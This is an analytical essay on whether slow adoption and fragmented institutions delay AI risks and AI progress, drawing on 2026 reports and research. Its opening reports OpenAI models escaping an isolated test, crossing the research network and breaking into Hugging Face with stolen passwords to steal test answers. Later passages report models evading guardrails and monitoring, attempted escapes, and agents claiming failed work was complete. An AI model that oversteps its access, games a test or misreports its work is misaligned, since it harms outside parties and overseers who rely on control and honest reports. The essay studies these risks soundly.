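OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal program through which the models could install software packages.

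The models found a flaw, unknown to its maker, in that program and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its servers with stolen passwords and additional unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it, and OpenAI's team had also noticed the unusual activity.

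The incident is good evidence that a developer's unreleased model can harm outsiders. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the models were trying to score well on a test and OpenAI had told them to hack. Narayanan and Kapoor could call it an ordinary failure of control that better isolation and closer monitoring would fix. But OpenAI thought it had isolated the models, and they escaped through a flaw that nobody there had found.

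*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating other cases in which models had escaped test environments, got round guardrails or tried to avoid monitoring. Most had no known victims, and some came from tests that companies had designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, where escape was the only way to complete the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so the total number of incidents depends as much on how often companies test as on how dangerous the models are. OpenAI nonetheless paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

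Two months later, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to control in internal tests. One of these models, a research version of Claude, had found the Riemann proof. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or to stop training new ones.

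The sources were anonymous, and some probably wanted their employers to slow down, but the companies' replies made the sources' account more credible. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If companies keep their best models to themselves, adoption by everyone else will be as slow as possible, but the danger of losing control inside the company will remain.

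*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. Seventeen of them raised the fear that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

### One user is enough

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow institutions don't hold back an attacker. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they explain that they base their forecast about jobs on the speed of adoption, but their view of misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action.

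AI models can already produce working attacks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that in May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of them (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%). Most other models managed fewer than 15. The gap suggests that for a short time only people with access to the best models could do this.

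AI companies are gatekeepers because they can refuse to help with an attack or to sell to someone. Attackers can bypass them by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, the developers' caution delays most attackers by a few months.

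A biological attack is harder because, besides information, the attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is difficult to learn from text. Suppliers can help prevent one by checking who orders synthetic DNA and what the sequence is for. But having many separate suppliers is a weakness if some check badly. If an attacker tries ten suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of spotting the problem and refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one sells.

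### Dangers that need many adopters

Slow adoption protects against mass unemployment more than against AI's other dangers. Even when AI can do a task, employers may keep the people who do it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan notes in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology* that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

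The protection may not last. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view that a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, as a new employee does, which would make the history of slower technologies a poor guide. They note that weak productivity figures are inconclusive, since productivity can stay flat for years while firms reorganise and then rise sharply.

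For critical services, the danger depends on how many organisations rely on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. AI didn't cause the failure, but a faulty update to an AI model that many hospitals use could do similar damage. Even if the hospitals had bought the model gradually over several years, it would fail in all of them at once. Slow adoption delays this danger, and a variety of suppliers limits how many hospitals one faulty update can affect.

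The last danger in the table is called gradual disempowerment. People hand over one decision after another because AI makes it better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take control back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this with older scenarios of a sudden AI takeover, and quotes a 2025 paper by Krook that expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy. The 2026 paper also finds gaps in the gradual scenarios that make their forecasts rather unlikely.

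Fragmentation should reduce the danger, because a court, a bank and a ministry that decide separately are unlikely to hand over control to AI at the same time. But if one bank lends more profitably by leaving its decisions to AI, competition may push its rivals to follow, without anyone having decided that all lending should work that way.

### Slow defenders

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. The body responsible for computer security in England's National Health Service told hospitals to install it, and repeated the advice in April. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. The National Audit Office later found that none of the 88 trusts inspected before the attack had passed. The inspectors had no power to make them improve.

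Hospitals sometimes have good reasons to delay updates. An update can stop an expensive scanner from working, and the scanner's maker may have to approve it first, whereas the attackers did not have to wait for a manufacturer.

Slow patching is still common years after WannaCry. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report estimated that organisations took about 55 days after patches were released to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are using.

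Suppose organisations keep patching at that rate, so that half of those still exposed fix the flaw every 55 days. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an attack will find 69% of them still exposed. With an AI that builds it in one day, the attacker will find 99% still exposed. To get back to 69%, organisations would have to patch 30 times as fast, halving the number exposed in less than two days.

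Some software doesn't have this problem. Phones and web browsers usually update themselves, so one company can fix millions of devices without asking each owner. Hospital equipment and water companies' machinery often can't be updated this way, because the owners need to schedule a shutdown or test the change.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of those it had inspected since September 2023 broke basic legal requirements on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. The agency had told states in 2023 to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but withdrew the instruction that October after three states and two industry associations challenged it in court.

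AI could help defenders too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years, automated tools have found flaws far faster than unaided people. Although anyone could download these tools, they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them more thoroughly. AI may well help a large software company in the same way, which can find a flaw, fix it and publish the patch by itself. But the 50,000 water systems still have to install the patch, and AI has done much less to speed that up.

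Defenders may also need permission that attackers don't. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it couldn't use the leading American models, because the US government had required their developers to limit the models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. Willison thinks this is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access. Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations responded by forming an alliance to develop open security tools, though Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort.

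### Is resilience enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering misuse with resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who report flaws in systems that don't belong to technology companies. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

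They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful models. Controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are widely known. They expect restrictions to gain a few months at most unless governments also control open-weight models and what researchers may publish. Narayanan adds in his slides that restrictions make the eventual shock more sudden, because society hasn't had time to prepare for it.

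Fragmentation also hampers resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many decision makers to cooperate, and that American government has accumulated so many points at which someone can block action that moving against a few AI companies looks easier. Some progress doesn't need cooperation, since a hospital that patches its computers is safer even if the next one doesn't. But shared warnings and money for the poorest organisations do depend on others, and small water companies lack both.

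The AI Futures Project agrees that such defences work against ordinary criminals, and that keeping AI under control is useful while it is roughly as capable as people. It doubts they would work against an AI much more capable than its human overseers. A good password stops most thieves but not a determined intelligence agency, so agencies care about the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers. The group thinks developers likewise have to make sure that AI doesn't want to attack us. If the defenders' AI is also misaligned, it may cooperate with the attacker's.

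Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, because further research might show that the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that people said much the same about COVID-19 in early 2020, when it would have been wise to prepare anyway. The comparison is a fair argument for preparing, but it isn't evidence of how likely misalignment is.

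Resilience is a better answer to the second and third dangers in the table than to the first. It limits the damage from a cyberattack or a pathogen whoever is responsible. But preventing a developer from losing control of its own model takes safeguards inside the company, which hospitals can't install. Hugging Face stopped the July attack, which shows that a well-defended target can cope with today's models. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team, though, and most water companies don't have one.

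## Could slow adoption or slow permits hold back AI development itself?

AI companies depend on outsiders for money, electricity and practical experience, so slow institutions could hold back the development of AI as well as its use. The effect on the leading companies looks small so far. Their revenue has grown quickly, they can often generate their own power, and AI now does a good deal of their research. Slow adoption would matter much more if investors lost confidence, or if dangerous capabilities turned out to be ten years away instead of one or two.

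### From customers to computers

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power to train larger models or run more experiments at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that more computing power also lets a company run more copies of a model as AI researchers.

Customers pay for some of those chips, and investors who expect more customers pay for the rest. GATE, an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, represents this as a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power makes AI more capable, and more capable AI automates more work. If hospitals, banks and governments held back from using AI, the loop would weaken.

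Customers have not held back much on AI spending. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would have been about $45 billion by July 2026, but by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by then.

Investment is larger still. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In January and February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, though some of Amazon's pays for warehouses. Investors are paying for adoption they expect later. Weak adoption would do the most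 damage if they stopped expecting that growth, which could happen suddenly.

Suppose spending on computing triples every year. A hundredfold rise then takes 4.2 years. If weak sales slowed the growth to a doubling each year, the same rise would take 6.6 years. Someone who thought a dangerous capability needed a hundred times today's spending might conclude that weak sales had delayed it by 2.4 years.

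If slow adoption or slow permits held back spending on computing, AI progress would slow by less than spending does, because chips also get cheaper and researchers find ways to get more out of them. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and better methods triple what each unit of computing achieves. A company that triples its spending each year then increases its effective computing 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year, and one that doubles its spending increases it 8.4-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes the first company 3.6 years and the second 4.3, a difference of about eight months. The true difference would be somewhat larger, because finding better methods takes experiments, which also need computing.

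Weak sales could even speed up research for a while. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and 64% to make its models more capable. If customers bought half as much, the company could move 9.5 points to research, increasing research computing by 15%. It would have less money for chips the following year, but it could still use the ones it already owns or rents.

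### Power and land

A one-gigawatt data centre uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its developer needs planning permission from a county or town, a connection from the local electricity company, and often new power stations and lines that other bodies have to approve. Few of these bodies have much to gain from better AI, and some residents expect only noise and higher bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

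Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. New power stations also wait to connect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its connection request to its first commercial power, up from less than two years in 2008.

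American governments have tried to shorten these waits and decide who pays. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer federal land for them. That October the energy secretary asked FERC to consider federal rules for connecting any user above 20 megawatts to the high-voltage network, which states and utilities had mostly handled. In December FERC told PJM, the big eastern grid operator, to write clear rules for data centres built beside power stations. In January 2026 the White House and several governors pressed PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power stations. In March seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged to pay for the power their data centres need.

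Some state legislation could speed up data centre construction, and some could slow it. A Texas law of June 2025 makes large electricity users applying for a grid connection disclose whether they have asked for the same connection elsewhere in the state, which helps to clear speculative requests out of the queue. It also lets the grid operator cut off big new users in an emergency. In early 2026, legislators in New York and several other states proposed temporary bans on new data centres.

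Fragmentation hurts power lines more than data centres. A data centre developer needs just one county to agree. If ten counties each have an independent 30% chance of approving a project within a year, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. A power line needs approval from every county along its route. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006, and began building it in 2023. AI companies don't have to train models near their users, so they can usually build where power is available instead of waiting for a line.

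An AI company can also bypass the queue for a grid connection by generating its own power. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, and ran much of it on gas turbines mounted on trailers. Environmental lawyers later counted as many as 35 turbines there. In July 2025 the county gave the company a permit for 15.

Companies can easily afford to pay more for electricity. Even at a high price of $100 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs about $0.9 billion a year. Industry estimates put the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt data centre at around $50 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle wastes about $10 billion a year, so it would make sense to pay double for electricity to open even a few months sooner.

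Companies that bypass the grid with their own gas turbines also face a queue. By late 2025 GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, had filled most of its production slots through 2028. A cheaper option might be to use the existing grid better. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that it could meet about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at the busiest times. That requires the kind of cooperation between utilities and customers that smart meters were supposed to bring.

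Power shortages and permits have probably delayed the leading companies' computing capacity by months rather than years. The delay may fall mainly on customers, because a company short of power can serve fewer of them to protect its research. The delay could grow if companies run out of good sites. According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, growth in energy, chip production and investment may slow soon.

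### Learning from use

Slow adoption might also deprive AI of practice. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is better than people at everything, because AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at the tests there, but might be much worse at other things than it looked.

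Reed argues that a computer program is a complete record of the work, so a model trained on many programs has learned from examples of the job being done. For most jobs, the available text only describes the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write well about how companies raise money without having been trained on a record of the steps anyone took to do it.

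One reply is that better methods will let AI learn from much less data, as people do. Reed answers that this won't help where no data exists. Another reply is that AI could practise in simulations. Reed thinks a simulation would be only as good as its designers' understanding of the task, and that some facts don't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them. AI companies already train models in artificial practice environments, but Reed cites an account in which each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single observed failure.

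AI might instead learn on the job once deployed. But Reed doubts that researchers could design a good method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on. If all this is right, hospitals and insurers that keep their data and their work to themselves are holding back general AI. To get around them, AI companies would have to set up their own businesses in one industry after another, which would take time and a lot of money.

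The argument does not apply to some skills that matter for safety. Reed makes an exception for coding, which models can practise without outsiders. The same exception covers finding and exploiting software flaws, because a model can try an attack on a test machine and see whether it works. Slow adoption could therefore delay an AI that runs a company well but have almost no effect on one that is good at cyberattacks.

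The December 2025 post also argues that AI probably doesn't need to be good at learning on the job or from little data to speed up AI research dramatically, though these may be real weaknesses. Bigger versions of current systems, trained in far more varied environments, might be enough. A large AI company also has its own contracts, budgets and thousands of employees for its models to work with. More than a billion people already use AI, so with users' permission, developers can observe a wide range of problems even if most firms use it lightly.

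Reed warns readers that the essay makes "bombastic claims", but its central claim is testable. Evidence that models trained mostly on coding and mathematics had become good at unrelated work, such as negotiating, would count heavily against it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, the most important adopter is the company that built it. The laboratories' own accounts suggest this adoption is well under way. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at the major AI companies. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. A company selling shares has reason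 to sound impressive, but it can also face lawsuits for misleading investors.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, checked some of this by spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

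If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project arrived at the same figure in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In the project's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the same test scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores come mainly from tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most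 informative.

AI has done much worse at research without clear answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers. Each paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed what the agent wrote. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments.

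The agent did all the engineering without help, and its ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. AI reviewers had warned the agent about many of the same faults while it worked, and it mostly responded by adding caveats. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

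Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The result favors the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study and had long argued that AI's effects will be gradual, though colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also took part. The biggest limitation is that the companies have released much stronger models since the summer of 2026, when the two tested were current. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

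An agent that doesn't notice its failures still needs a person to check its work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, reports that in one set of tests with ten models, 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. It also reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks when both had little time, but lost when both had a lot.

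METR's findings are compatible with these. A human researcher can choose the question and notice when an approach has failed, while an agent writes the code and runs the experiments. Progress could easily double that way even if no agent could write a good paper alone. The disagreement is about how quickly agents' judgement will improve. If it improves as quickly as their coding has, human researchers will have nothing left to contribute, and outsiders won't be needed either. If it improves slowly, people will remain the bottleneck inside the laboratory. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

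### What a six-week delay achieves

For comparison, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

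Both can be right, because Amodei was measuring the delay against rivals' progress. A company that postpones one big training run can use its staff and chips for other research in the meantime, and the run then benefits from what the researchers learn. Other companies also carry on as before.

The project has made the same kind of estimate for stronger measures. The first three estimates in the table are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last is from Larsen and Dean.

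| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Postpone one training run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
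| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Roughly a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself rapidly |

The longer delays come from cutting research inputs throughout the period. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it has a reason to call a voluntary six-week delay inadequate. However, Lifland thinks the model's figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

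The model behind these numbers starts with the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and extends that trend to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. It then tracks "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding and better taste speed up research, which improves both again. This cycle slows as ideas get harder to find, and it is also held back by limited computing power for experiments. In most of the simulations, better software contributes more than extra computing power, which helps to explain why one late training run matters so little. The group acknowledges that many of the settings are guesses, and that the model leaves out possible shortages of data.

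More importantly for fragmentation, the model leaves out the rest of the economy. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, notes that it assumes computing power will grow about 2.8-fold a year whatever happens to progress, so the forecast would stay the same even if hospitals cancelled every AI contract. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has the same limitation, unlike Epoch AI's GATE. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses AI companies' revenue to estimate how close AI is to automating coding, but revenue doesn't affect how many chips a company can buy in its forecasts.

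ronbodkin's own version tries to allow for something like Reed's argument. It separates two kinds of research judgement. One is picking small experiments whose gains carry over to a full-sized model, which a company can check by training the model. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check without real use. In the AI Futures model, taste improves by three standard deviations (a measure of the spread among human researchers) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin kept that rate for the first kind and assumed half a standard deviation for the second. AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything then arrives in February 2029. With the faster rate for both, it arrives in June 2027.

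So a 20-month difference depends on one assumed number that nobody has measured. Fixed growth in computing power is a reasonable assumption for a year or two, unless the market crashes, but a poor one for ten years. Companies have already ordered much of the equipment they will use in 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to do all AI research by the end of that year, disappointing sales would come too late to change the date much. If that takes until the 2030s, investors will have had several years to see whether hospitals, banks and factories are buying AI, and could cut funding if they aren't.
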